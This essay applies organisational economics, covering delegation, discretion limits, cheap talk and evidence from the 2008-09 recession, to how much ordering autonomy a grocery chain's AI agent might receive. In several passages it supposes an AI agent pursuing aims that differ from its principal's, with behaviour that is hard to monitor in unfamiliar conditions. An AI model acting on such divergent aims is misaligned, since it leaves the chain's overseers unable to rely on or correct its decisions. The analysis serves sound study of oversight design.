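# How much autonomy to grant AI agents when conditions change: delegation and decision rights under volatility

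## Decision rights, AI agents and the kinds of volatility

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as placing an order or running code. An organisation that uses one must decide which actions it may take by itself. A grocery chain, for instance, must decide whether an agent may change each shop's daily order without approval, and whether the answer should change when demand becomes unstable. Organisational economics, which studies how firms divide up decisions, generally holds that unstable conditions favour leaving a decision to whoever has the local information, though central control can do better if the shops must coordinate. That reasoning was developed for human staff, and it is less clear that it applies to AI agents.

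Retailers already face this choice. In June, Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) described chains that are starting to use AI to work out what to order and to make deals with suppliers. The same month Afresh (2026), which sells ordering software to grocers, announced that the American chain Grocery Outlet would use its product in every department of more than 500 independently operated stores, and that the operators would keep their autonomy. Both can hold only if someone specifies who makes the final decision on an order.

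### A grocery chain's ordering problem

In an invented chain of shops, each shop has a standing order of 100 crates a day. Each morning somebody picks a deviation from that order, *a*, where +10 means ten extra crates and −10 means ten fewer. The deviation that would suit the shop best that day is the local shock, θ. It is equally likely to fall anywhere between −L and +L, so it averages zero and has variance σ² = L²/3. The chain's loss is the squared distance from the ideal, (a − θ)². A miss of 2 crates gives a loss of 4 and a miss of 6 gives a loss of 36, so one large mistake does more damage than several small ones.

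Suppose L is 12 in an ordinary week. The variance, σ², is then 144/3 = 48. If nobody changes the standing order, the loss each day is θ², which averages σ², or 48. The variance therefore measures both how much local circumstances vary and how much the chain loses per day, on average, by ignoring them.

Squared loss treats one crate too many the same as one crate too few, but real shops do not. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI ordering agents in a more realistic set-up, where a missed sale costs the shop its margin *p*, a leftover unit costs a holding charge *h*, and the ratio p/(p + h) indicates how far to lean towards overstocking. Squared loss is less realistic, but the sums can be done by hand.

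### Principals, delegates and bias

A decision right is the recognised power to choose an action and have it carried out. The principal is the person or organisation that owns the outcome and allocates the right, here the chain's head office. The delegate is whoever receives it, human or AI. (Economists say "agent", which invites confusion with "AI agent".)

A delegate's bias, written *b*, is the gap between the action the delegate prefers and the one the principal would want with the same information. A shop manager who hates empty shelves might see θ perfectly and still order θ + 3 every day, at a daily loss of 9. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of item and store in a supermarket chain and found that managers consistently changed the orders an automated system advised. It considers whether they did so because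 their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimising cost or because they think the system gets things wrong. Only the difference in incentives is bias in the sense of *b*.

Psychologists use the same word for errors of judgement. *AIM-Bench* (2025) tested large language models, which most current AI agents run on, as inventory managers and found human-like errors in most of them, such as chasing the latest demand figure or anchoring on the average. Supermarket staff make similar errors. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* reports that they tend to order less than the system proposes after a product has sold out, apparently because they can't see the sales the shop missed while the shelf was empty. Better information can correct such mistakes, but it doesn't help when a delegate has different goals from whoever delegated the decision.

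An AI agent has no career and no dislike of angry customers, but Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that bias may come from how developers build it. A designer cannot fully specify what the system should pursue, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every contingency, and whatever is left out can create a gap between the two parties' aims. Baek and colleagues found a possible example. When they changed the costs to make overstocking much more attractive, the share of periods in which a language model had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, while the share under a standard ordering formula rose from 47% to 60%. The model's tendency to overstock barely changed with the principal's costs, though poor arithmetic could produce the same pattern as a difference in aims.

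### Formal and real authority

The official right to decide can be worth little in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes this right, called formal authority, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a subordinate proposes a project and the principal may overrule it. Each tries to learn what the available projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed principal accepts the proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse and their interests overlap enough to make the proposal worth having. The subordinate therefore has real authority when only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

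For example, the principal could be a head-office buyer and the subordinate an AI agent. If the buyer has time to examine one order in five, and the agent produces a usable proposal for nine orders in ten, the agent in effect decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of orders, though it has formal authority over none. If the buyer has twice as many shops and so examines only one order in ten, the agent's share rises to 81% without any change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and a volatile week tends to bring both.

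Afresh (2026) said in a March release that store teams follow more than 95% of its software's recommendations. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't show whether staff check the recommendations and agree with them or have stopped checking.

Some human-run chains split authority the other way round, with head office advising and the store deciding. Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2023), in *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, studied the LCBO, Ontario's government-owned alcohol retailer, whose 634 store managers decided when and how much to order. Head office sent them suggested quantities based on the previous week's sales, while the managers could see the current day's. The study used two years of daily data to simulate head office taking over the decision. In the simulation, centralizing removed the effect of differences in managers' skill and in how they perceived costs,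 which cut ordering and storage costs by 23% on average, though by only 3.7% at the median store. Head office's older demand information offset nearly all of this gain, so annual profit rose by just 2%. Much of that offsetting loss came from the one-week delay in sales data, which an AI agent with a live sales feed would not have.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees. The chain's AI agent might only advise, leaving the shop manager to enter the order. It might place orders after someone approves them. It might order on its own within a discretion limit, say 10 crates either side of the standing order, and pass larger changes to a human. Or it might order freely, with staff reviewing the results later.

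Engineers have drawn up scales of this kind for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea remote operation. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission, so the agent is close to acting within limits. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by using an emergency off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several of these scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

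How authority is split between people and an AI agent can affect performance even when the software stays the same. Baek and colleagues had 69 people play an inventory game in a classroom under different splits, and scored their profit as a share of an ideal in which the shop meets all demand and never holds leftover stock. People who read the agent's recommendation and reasoning and then entered the order themselves scored 0.534. When the agent placed the orders and people could send it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. That is about what people scored with a plain formula and no AI agent (0.466) and slightly below the agent working alone (0.482), so occasional guidance did not improve the agent's results. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or better channels for guidance could narrow or reverse the gap between the two arrangements.

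### Three kinds of volatility

Demand can become unstable in several ways, and they do not all point to the same decision-maker.

Local shocks can grow larger. A street festival fills one shop while unrelated roadworks empty another. If L doubles from 12 to 24, the variance rises from 48 to 192, so the loss from ignoring local circumstances quadruples. Past data remain useful, because this year's festival brings in roughly the same sales as last year's, but knowing what is happening outside a particular shop today becomes more valuable.

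A common shock hits many shops at the same time. In a heatwave, every shop wants more bottled water, but the warehouse has a limited supply. Head office can read the weather forecast as well as any shop can, and each shop's order now reduces what is left for the others. Local knowledge therefore adds less, and coordinating orders matters more.

After a regime change, past data no longer show which action is right. For example, if a discount supermarket opens across the road from a shop, the shop's demand might drop permanently from 100 crates a day to 60. Four days later, an ordering rule that averages the last 20 days would still put demand at 92. The older data now make the estimate worse, and whoever noticed the supermarket is better placed to decide how much to order.

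Real events often mix these kinds of volatility. A lockdown reaches every shop on the same day, empties the city centre while filling the suburbs, and makes last year's sales useless as a guide. Still, much of the disagreement about autonomy in unstable conditions comes from treating volatility as one thing. People who want to give the shops more freedom tend to have the festival in mind, while people who want tighter control are thinking of the warehouse running out of stock, and both can be right about their own case.

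Some results from Baek and colleagues show how much the kind of change matters. They compared a standard ordering formula, a language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) ordering alone, and the formula using the model's demand forecasts. The scores are again profit as a share of the ideal.

| Demand pattern in Baek and colleagues | Formula alone | Language model alone | Formula with the model's forecasts |
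|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.802 | 0.653 | 0.780 |
| Size of the swings changes | 0.706 | 0.583 | 0.660 |
| Lasting drop | 0.557 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Upward trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.791 |
| Several shifts in a row | 0.700 | 0.628 | 0.699 |

The formula did best when demand was steady or when only the size of its swings changed. When demand was steady, the model sometimes treated noise as a pattern. The model's forecasts helped most when demand moved in one direction and did not come back, the simplest kind of regime change. The advantage disappeared when demand shifted several times in a row. In a separate group of problems, deliveries arrived at unpredictable times or never came. The formula, which assumes a fixed delivery time, scored 0.154 on these problems, compared with 0.385 for a model that could override it. Each row of the table is based on 48 problems and a single model, so the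 ranking is more reliable than the exact gaps. Each problem also involves only one product, so the effect of shocks shared across a supply chain was not tested.

### Burns and Stalker and contingency theory

The idea that instability should change who decides predates all of these models. In *The Management of Innovation*, Burns and Stalker (1961) contrasted mechanistic and organic firms. A mechanistic firm has precisely defined jobs, instructions that run down a hierarchy, and knowledge concentrated at the top. They thought this structure suited stable conditions. An organic firm works as a network in which people keep redefining their tasks with one another. It suits changing conditions, which create problems that fall within nobody's job description.

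In Burns and Stalker's account of an organic firm, whoever is best informed about the problem at hand takes the lead. Colleagues settle by consensus who that is, and nobody has a standing right to decide. Later summaries, such as EBSCO's reference entry, depart slightly from this by equating the mechanistic form with centralised decisions and the organic form with decentralised ones. Burns and Stalker also thought that shared beliefs about the firm's values and goals had to make up for the missing hierarchy. A chain that delegates its ordering to an AI agent decentralises the decision but cannot assume that the agent shares those beliefs.

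They did not recommend the organic form in general either. They wrote that "there is no optimum type of management system", and that a firm moving between stability and change may also move between the two forms. Their position, that the best structure depends on the circumstances, became known as contingency theory. The evidence for it is hard to combine because researchers have measured the two forms inconsistently, as Kessler, Nixon and Nord (2017) found when they reviewed the empirical studies in *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures*.

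*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, applies the theory to AI. It suggests that rigid hierarchical checks are enough in stable environments, while high uncertainty requires humans to intervene through escalation as problems arise. The paper argues this by analogy and reports no test of it. The proposal also depends on people having time to handle many escalations at once.

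### What the case for delegation assumes

The usual argument for delegating in volatile conditions relies on three assumptions that hold reasonably well for a shop manager but less obviously for an AI agent.

One is that the delegate sees the local shock. The manager walks past the festival barriers on the way to work. An AI agent can respond to the festival only if it appears in the data the agent receives, such as the sales feed, the calendar or a note from someone.

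Another assumption is that the delegate's bias is stable. Head office can allow for a manager who orders three crates too many, provided the excess is still three in a bad week. Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. A regime change also produces complex situations unlike those the agent was trained on, and they warn that its behaviour in such situations remains poorly understood.

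The argument also assumes that the principal can easily take the decision back. Tomašev and colleagues say that delegation should depend partly on reversibility, with stricter controls on actions that nobody can undo. Head office can revoke an AI agent's ordering permission in a minute, but the strawberries already on the lorry will still arrive, and somebody then has to work out tomorrow's order for every shop.

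## Why volatility favours delegation to a better-informed party

If all three assumptions hold for the shop manager, and head office knows how widely shocks vary but learns nothing about today's shock, the case for delegation depends on how two losses compare.

### Variance against bias

A manager with a bias of *b* crates orders θ + *b* every morning. Her order always misses the ideal by *b*, so the loss from delegation is b². If head office decides instead, its best choice is to keep the standing order, which loses σ² because it ignores local circumstances. Changing the standing order by any fixed amount *a* would add a² to that loss. Delegation is therefore better when b² is less than σ².

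The cost of not knowing θ grows with the square of L, while the cost of the manager's error stays the same. Suppose she always orders 2 crates too many, which costs the chain 4 a day. In a quiet week, with L = 3, head office would cost it 3 a day, so head office should decide. In a volatile week, with L = 10, head office would cost it 33.3 a day, so the manager should decide. She becomes the better choice once L exceeds about 3.5.

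Head office's loss depends on the variance it cannot predict. If weather forecasts and regional sales figures let it predict 90% of the variance in the volatile week, its loss drops from 33.3 to 3.33 and central control is again the better choice. Volatility therefore favours the manager only when she can see its causes and head office can't, which is more likely with a street festival than with a heatwave. The comparison also assumes that one shop's order does not affect another's and that the manager reads the shock correctly, since her errors would add to b².

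### Discretion limits

Head office can also let the manager decide within a limit. In the late 1970s the economist Bengt Holmström asked which actions a principal should permit when she cannot use pay to correct the delegate's bias. If the manager always wants more stock, the useful limit is a cap on orders, since a minimum would do nothing to restrain that bias.

Under a cap, the manager orders θ + *b* when that is below the cap, and orders the cap on days when she would like more. Moving the cap changes the order only on those days, so head office should set it at the average ideal deviation on those days. A cap of *c* binds when θ is above *c* − *b*. The shocks on such days are spread evenly from *c* − *b* to *L*, so they average (*c* − *b* + *L*)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives *c* = *L* − *b*.

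That cap binds on a fraction b/L of days. On those days the ideal deviations are spread evenly over a range of 2b crates centred on the cap, and the loss averages b²/3. On all other days the loss is b². The average loss over all days is therefore b² − 2b³/(3L), provided b is no greater than L.

| Who decides (the manager's bias is 2 crates) | Daily loss in a quiet week (L = 3) | Daily loss in a volatile week (L = 10) |
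|---|---|---|
| Head office | 3.00 | 33.33 |
| Manager, no cap | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Manager, cap of 1 crate above the standing order | 2.22 | 14.08 |
| Manager, cap of 8 crates above the standing order | 4.00 | 3.47 |

The best cap is 1 crate in the quiet week and 8 in the volatile one, so limits should widen as volatility rises. In the quiet week, delegating with a cap works better than leaving the decision to head office, even though delegating without one works worse. Without a cap, delegation is better only if the manager's bias is below about 0.58L, but with the right cap it is better for any bias below L.

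The table also shows what happens when the limit isn't updated. A cap of 1 left over from a quiet week costs 14.08 a day in a volatile one, three and a half times as much as having no cap. That is 10.61 a day more than the best cap, whereas having no cap costs only 0.53 more. A cap of 8 left over from a volatile week has no effect in a quiet one, because the manager never wants more than 5 extra crates then. If the bias is small and steady, a head office that is unsure of its limit should therefore choose a looser one.

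That advice depends heavily on the bias staying small. If the delegate's bias jumped from 2 crates to 20 in the volatile week, the loss under unlimited discretion would be 400 a day. With the cap of 8, the order would sit at the cap every day and the loss would be about 97. That is three-quarters less, but still worse than if head office decided. Someone who trusts a shop manager's habits and doubts an AI agent's could reasonably set different limits for the two, even if both had the same bias last month.

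*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the research that followed Holmström. When losses are squared, the bias is constant and the probabilities meet a regularity condition, no rule does better than one that permits a range of actions, not even a rule that uses a lottery. The evenly spread shocks of the grocery example meet that condition. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) studied a wider class of cases, including some in which the bias varies with circumstances, and found that the best rule may forbid actions in the middle of the range.

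More volatility may also not call for wider limits when circumstances come in only a few distinct kinds. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that the best rules then have a different structure, and that the "Uncertainty Principle", under which more uncertainty calls for more discretion, may fail. Suppose a shop has only festival days, when the ideal deviation is +10, and dead days, when it is −10. Head office could permit only those two orders. On a dead day the manager would like −8, but the closer permitted order is −10, so she picks the right one and the loss is zero. If head office permitted the whole range between the two, she would order −8. As the number of possible circumstances grows, the best rules converge on Holmström's.

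A principal may also offer discretion to help persuade someone to take the job. In *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, Augias and Uhe (2025) find that the principal grants more discretion when the delegate has better outside alternatives, assuming a constant bias and a standard class of probability distributions. An AI agent has no other employer to go to, so this reason for granting discretion probably applies to staff but not to software.

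### Asking for a report instead

Suppose the manager knows θ and reports it to head office, which has the right aims and chooses the order. If she is biased, she has a reason to distort her report. On a day when θ is 4, she wants 6 extra crates, so she will report 6 if head office believes whatever she tells it. If head office learns to subtract 2, she will report 8, and exact reports soon become uninformative.

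Vague reports can still be credible. Economists study them with a model of "cheap talk" that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982, in which messages can be sent without effort or penalty and nobody can check them. In the volatile week, the manager with a bias of 2 can credibly send one of two messages. "Low" covers shocks from −10 to −4, and head office responds with the average of that range, −7. "High" covers shocks from −4 to 10, and head office responds with the average of that range, +3. When the shock θ is −4, the manager wants −2, which is halfway between −7 and +3. For lower shocks she prefers the low order and for higher shocks the high one, so she has no reason to lie.

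The average loss under this arrangement is 12.3, compared with 33.3 if head office ignored the manager. But it is three times what head office would lose by letting her decide. In the quiet week even two messages won't work, because she would call every day "high", so head office would learn nothing and lose 3. In the grocery example, delegation beats asking whenever the manager's answer carries any information.

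*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) established the general result that a principal does better to hand control to a better-informed delegate than to ask for a report, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty about the environment. Volatility adds to that uncertainty, so it strengthens the case for delegating over both asking for a report and deciding without the delegate's information. Dessein also shows that the principal sometimes does best to give control to an intermediary. In the grocery chain, that might be a regional manager whose aims lie between head office's and the shop's.

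Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. The grocery example suggests why. If the manager orders 3 extra crates, head office can work out that θ is 1 and that the standing order is closer to the ideal than hers, so it will want to refuse. A manager who expects this will change her orders to get them approved, and they'll no longer reveal θ. Head office gains a little by vetoing one order but loses the information it was relying on. This reasoning applies to a delegate who knows the right order but wants a different one. It leaves out the other common purpose of approval, catching mistakes.

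The case against asking for advice is weaker when the principal doesn't know how biased the delegate is. In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) extend the cheap-talk model to an expert with an uncertain bias and find that the principal may then prefer to keep control and ask, in contrast to Dessein's result. Part of the reason is that the loss from delegation is the square of the bias. If the manager's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 4, it still averages 2, but the average daily loss rises from 4 to (0 + 16)/2 = 8. Uncertain bias is the more relevant case for AI because, as Hadfield and Koh warn, nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising.

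Dessein's result may also not carry over to AI agents because it depends on a delegate who distorts reports to steer the outcome. An AI agent that forecasts demand without regard to the decision that follows would not do that, so head office could apply its own costs to the agent's forecast. The language model that Baek and colleagues tested had no evident motive to mislead, and under all five demand patterns it did better supplying forecasts to the ordering formula than placing orders itself.

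### When nobody knows the probabilities

To set the caps described so far, head office has to know how the shocks are distributed, and in volatile conditions it may not. When a discount supermarket opens across the road, head office has no records to show how often demand will fall by 5 crates or by 40. One might object that comparing b² with σ² then becomes useless, because head office can't calculate σ².

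He and colleagues study this case. Their principal knows the range within which the shock must fall but has no view on how likely each value is. She judges a rule by the largest expected loss it could produce at any value of the shock. They call this loss regret because she would lose nothing if she knew the shock, and they look for the rule that minimises the largest regret.

In the grocery chain example, if the rule cannot involve chance, full delegation limits the loss to b² and keeping the standing order limits it to L². Head office should therefore delegate fully when the bias is below L and not at all when it is above. No cap can improve on the better of these two guarantees, because any rule that lets the order respond to circumstances has some shock at which the manager either gets exactly the order she wants, which gives a loss of b², or overshoots by even more.

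Judging by worst cases favours delegation more strongly than judging by averages. In the quiet week head office does better on average, 3 against 4, but its worst case is 9 and the manager's is 4. In the volatile week the worst case is 100 for head office and still 4 for the manager. The cap of L − b doesn't worsen the manager's worst case, so head office could keep it in the hope that shocks are evenly spread, though it would still need to know L.

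Head office can improve its guarantee by choosing the rule at random. In one of He and colleagues' examples, converted into crates, the manager has a bias of 3 in a week with L = 3, and any rule without chance has a worst case of 9. Suppose head office instead draws lots each morning. With probability 1/3 it fixes the order at 1.5 crates below the standing order, and with probability 2/3 it lets the manager choose anything from the standing order up to 3 crates above it. The fixed order does badly when demand is high and the range does badly when demand is low or middling. Because no level of demand is bad for both, the worst case falls to 6.75.

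The best rule always allows a low default order, forbids orders just above it, and sometimes lets the manager choose freely from a higher range whose floor and ceiling head office draws at random. The default is lower than the manager would like even on the worst day, so without the forbidden band she would always order slightly more. With it, she leaves the default only when conditions are good enough to justify a big jump. The randomness adds risk, which neither side likes. Higher orders must carry more of it so that orders can rise with demand without tempting the manager to exaggerate.

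He and colleagues show that a staged approval process can produce the same outcome. The principal announces how far a request must depart from the default, the delegate decides whether to make it, and a lottery determines whether it succeeds. They compare this with firms that keep investment at a routine level until a project clears a hurdle, then commit a lot of money to it.

In the chain's terms, the worst case under the best random rule is b²(1 − ½e^(1 − 2L/b))². For the manager with a bias of 3 and L = 3, that is 5.99, well below 9. For the manager with a bias of 2, it is 3.48 in the quiet week and 3.9995 in the volatile week, against 4 under full delegation. When shocks are large relative to the bias, the random rule therefore adds very little, and letting the manager decide is almost the best that a head office without probabilities can do.

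If head office knows only the largest bias the manager might have, the same rule, set for that value, is still the best. But the best rule changes if head office knows slightly more. He and colleagues cite work in which the principal knows the average shock but not the rest of the distribution, and the best rule is again an ordinary range or a random choice among such ranges.

Head office must still know the range of possible shocks, and a regime change can alter that too. In the earlier example, demand fell from 100 crates to 60, a shock of −40 in a chain that expected nothing beyond 10 either way. A manager with a bias of 2 and no lower limit on her orders would follow demand down and still cost the chain 4 a day, while the standing order would cost it 1,600. The objection about missing probabilities therefore weakens the case for finely tuned limits more than the case for delegation, provided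 the delegate has noticed the change.

### Firms in the Great Recession

The largest test of these claims in real firms comes from the recession of 2008–09. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) compared firms that had left decisions to local plant managers before the recession with firms that had kept them at headquarters.

There are two opposing predictions about which firms do better in a crisis. On the "localist" view, decentralised firms should do better because a crisis changes conditions quickly and makes local information more valuable. On the "centralist" view, centralised firms should do better because a crisis requires painful, coordinated decisions that local managers will resist. Managers have long argued over this. In the slump of 1920–21, one senior manager at the chemical company DuPont called for a "dictator"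 with full authority to meet the crisis, while another wanted to decentralise so that each business could adapt. In 2009 the Economist Intelligence Unit recommended decentralisation in June and centralisation in December.

Aghion and colleagues set out both views in a small model based on Aghion and Tirole's. A plant manager knows which of two courses is better for the firm but sometimes prefers the other. Under central control, headquarters monitors the early results and reverses the manager's choice if they show it was wrong. The gain from central control is P × (1 − α) × D − C, where P is the chance that early results reveal a wrong choice, α is the probability that the manager's preferred course is also best for the firm, D is the damage when it isn't, and C is the cost of monitoring.

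A recession can move this gain in either direction. It may raise D, because managers resist closures and layoffs, and that favours central control. It also adds noise to the results, which lowers P. Suppose a bad choice costs a shop 4 and luck moves the result by up to 2 either way. Head office can then always tell which choice the manager made. If luck moves the result by up to 10 either way, it can tell only one time in five. Volatility favours delegation here because it makes central correction less effective, not because it makes the manager more useful. The same noise would also make it hard for head office to notice if a delegate began to decide badly.

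#### Data and measures

One dataset came from interviews, mostly in the summer of 2006, with plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries: France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Japan, Poland, Portugal, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Interviewers asked how much the manager could invest without headquarters' approval, and who really decided on new products, on sales and marketing, and on hiring permanent staff. The managers didn't know anyone was scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firm's financial results. Sales figures were available for 1,330 of the firms.

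The other dataset came from a Census Bureau survey and covered about 8,800 American plants belonging to 3,150 firms. The survey asked similar questions, plus two more on pay rises and prices. It went out in 2010 and also asked managers to describe 2005, so its measure of how decentralised a plant was before the recession depends on memory, a weakness the 2006 interviews don't have.

Aghion and colleagues measured how hard the recession hit by the change in exports between 2006–07 and 2008–09. They calculated this change by industry and country for the interviewed firms, and by each plant's own products for the American plants. As a check, they used the durability of an industry's goods, since customers can put off buying a new machine more easily than food. They measured turbulence by product churn, which is the number of products a plant adds or drops between censuses divided by the average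 number it makes. They also measured it by how much the monthly share returns of listed firms in the industry varied.

#### Results

In industries whose exports fell, sales shrank by 8.2% a year at the more decentralised of the interviewed firms and by 11.8% at the more centralised ones (11.0% according to the values behind the article's chart). The figures for American plants were almost the same, at 8% for decentralised plants and 11% for centralised ones. In industries whose exports did not fall, decentralised firms did no better than centralised ones, and if anything slightly worse.

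For each 1% fall in an industry's exports, a firm with average decentralisation lost an estimated 0.06 percentage points of annual sales growth, while a firm one standard deviation more decentralised lost about 0.02 points. Decentralised firms also did better on productivity, which counts against the idea that they protected sales while centralised rivals became more efficient. They did better on profits and stock-market value in both datasets, but those differences were statistically significant only in the American one.

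The timing also fits. The two groups grew at similar rates before 2008, the gap opened during the recession, and it closed after about five years. Aghion and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years as a placebo test and found an effect close to zero.

There is good but partial evidence that turbulence explains the advantage of decentralised plants. These plants did relatively better in industries where product churn rose more. Adding churn to the analysis reduced the estimated export effect by about a quarter and made it statistically insignificant. Adding share-price volatility in the ten-country data reduced it by roughly 30%. Aghion and colleagues conclude that turbulence accounts for at least part of the advantage. A stronger conclusion would not be justified, because most of the estimated effect remains after controlling for turbulence.

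#### Other explanations

A recession might make delegation safer because managers who fear losing their jobs if the firm goes bankrupt have more reason to act in its interest. Aghion and colleagues tested this using measures of bankruptcy risk, such as a firm's debts and whether it had borrowed from Lehman Brothers or a similarly exposed bank. Firms at greater risk did tend to perform worse, but accounting for that risk hardly changed the advantage of decentralised firms. However, the matched sample had only about 2,000 observations, and many of the estimates from it were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

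The result held when Aghion and colleagues allowed for the possibility that decentralised firms were simply better firms, by controlling for management quality, staff education, size, profit margins, use of data and union strength. It also held when they compared plants within the same firm, which removes anything that all of a firm's plants share. They did not find that a lower need for coordination in the downturn explained the result. Of the 17 indicators of that need they tried, such as having plants in several countries, only one made a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

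The kind of decision mattered more, with the advantage coming mainly from local control over sales, marketing and new products, and much less from control over hiring and investment. We would expect this if the advantage depended on local managers' knowledge of customers. A shop's daily order is closer to the first group of decisions than to the second.

#### Limits of the study

Nobody assigned firms to be centralised or decentralised at random, and Aghion and colleagues found no outside influence on decentralisation that could substitute for random assignment. They instead assume that firms had adapted to the conditions they expected, that the recession surprised them, and that reorganising takes time. Some unmeasured quality of decentralised plants could still have helped them in the industries that suffered most, although the comparison within firms makes that less likely.

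Aghion and colleagues find only that decentralisation appears to benefit the average firm in bad times. They don't claim it is the best way to run a firm, and they expect it to be the wrong choice in many environments. The abstract of an earlier version, circulated in 2017, made the bolder claim that differences in organisation accounted for about 15% of the differences in countries' growth after the crisis. The published abstract omits this claim. The calculation behind the figure attributes almost all of France's and Japan's growth shortfall against the United States to centralisation, but almost none of Britain's. It implies that Sweden should have grown faster than the United States, because Swedish firms were more decentralised, but Sweden grew more slowly.

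A recession is also a common shock, so by the earlier reasoning it ought to favour head office. It seems not to have done so because conditions in the worst-affected industries also became more turbulent. A heatwave that raises demand for water in every shop, without changing much else, might well favour head office.

The advantage went to firms whose plant managers already had authority when the recession began. The study found signs that firms facing larger shocks decentralised more afterwards, but it didn't test whether handing over authority during a crisis helps. Early in 1920, a committee of young managers at DuPont proposed decentralising. Senior managers objected, and the company adopted the change only in September 1921, after the slump had brought major losses on every product except explosives.

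## When volatility favours central control

The comparison of b² with σ² leaves out the effects that shops have on one another. Shops share lorries and warehouses, so an order that suits one shop can raise costs at another. A manager who responds closely to her own customers may therefore leave the chain worse off, especially in a volatile week, when she has more changes to respond to.

### Two shops and one lorry

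Suppose a single lorry supplies two shops, and the depot can pack it most cheaply when both order the same amount. Staff have to repack whenever the orders differ, at a cost that rises with the square of the gap. The chain's total daily loss is then

(a₁ − θ₁)² + (a₂ − θ₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)²

where *k* is the coordination need, the cost to the chain when the shops' actions fail to fit together. Neither manager is biased, and the two shocks are independent.

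If each manager matches her own shock, the first two terms are zero and the gap between the orders equals the gap between the shocks. The square of that gap averages 2σ², so the chain loses 2kσ² on average. A head office that knows both shocks would compromise, shrinking the gap between the orders to 1/(1 + 2k) of the gap between the shocks. With k = 0.8 and shocks of +8 and −5, it would choose +4 and −1. Each shop then misses its ideal by 4 crates, but the gap between the orders falls from 13 crates to 5 and the total loss falls from 135.2 to 52. Under head office control, the chain loses 2kσ²/(1 + 2k) on average, plus a fixed cost, here 5 a day, for gathering the shops' reports.

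| Coordination need and volatility | Each shop follows its own shock | Each shop holds back | Informed head office |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8, quiet week (L = 3) | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| k = 0.8, volatile week (L = 10) | 53.3 | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| k = 0.1, quiet week (L = 3) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| k = 0.1, volatile week (L = 10) | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.6 |

Head office does better than shops that follow their own shocks once L exceeds about 3.9 when k is 0.8, but L has to reach about 21 when k is 0.1. Over the range in the table, more volatility therefore moves the decision to head office only when coordination matters.

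The middle column shows what an unbiased manager could do without any reports. She knows her own shock but not the other shop's, so she assumes the other order will be near the standing one and adjusts hers by only 1/(1 + k) of her shock. If k is 0.8 and her shop could use 9 extra crates, she orders 5 extra. The chain then loses 2kσ²/(1 + k), or 29.6 in the volatile week, not far above head office's 25.5. Much of the apparent advantage of central control therefore comes from comparing it with managers who ignore the lorry.

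A heatwave would weaken the case for head office control in this example, because both shops' orders would rise together and the lorry would still be easy to pack. The reason for head office to step in would be the warehouse's limited stock. A shock that affects both shops therefore calls for central control when they compete for the same stock, but there is less need for it when they only need their orders to match.

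### Managers who favour their own unit

Managers often ignore the lorry because their pay and reputation depend on their own unit. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) show in *When does coordination require centralization?* that centralising to solve this problem can be a mistake, even when coordination matters far more than adapting to local conditions.

The disagreement is old. The business historian Alfred Chandler saw coordination by a managerial hierarchy as the central function of the modern firm. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors for many years, thought divisions could coordinate by talking. In 1923 he set up a committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each general manager kept full control of their own division's operations.

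In the model, two divisions face the same kind of loss as the two shops. Each manager sees only his own local shock, and head office sees neither. Head office wants to maximise total profit. Each manager puts a weight λ on his own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. The weight λ ranges from ½, where he cares about both equally, to 1, where he cares only about his own. Under central control, both managers report to head office, which then chooses both actions. Under decentralisation, the managers send each other messages and then choose separately. Managers can exaggerate in these messages because no one can verify them and lying carries no direct penalty.

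Under central control, managers expect head office to impose a compromise, so they overstate their shocks, and head office learns less than they know. Under decentralisation, each manager makes full use of what he knows about his own division, but he responds to it too strongly and can't be sure what the other manager will do. In the grocery chain with k = 0.8, if managers cared only about their own shops, the gap between their orders would be 56% of the gap between their shocks, even if each knew both shocks, compared with 38% if head office decided.

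As coordination becomes more important (a higher k), head office gives less weight to each division's circumstances. Managers respond by exaggerating more, so their reports to head office become less informative. Their messages to each other become more informative, because each has more reason to take account of what the other is about to do. When k = 0.8 and managers care only about their own divisions, head office still can't account for 7% of the variance in each division's shock after hearing the reports, and each manager can't account for 21% of the variance in the other's shock. Both figures approach 14% as k grows without limit.

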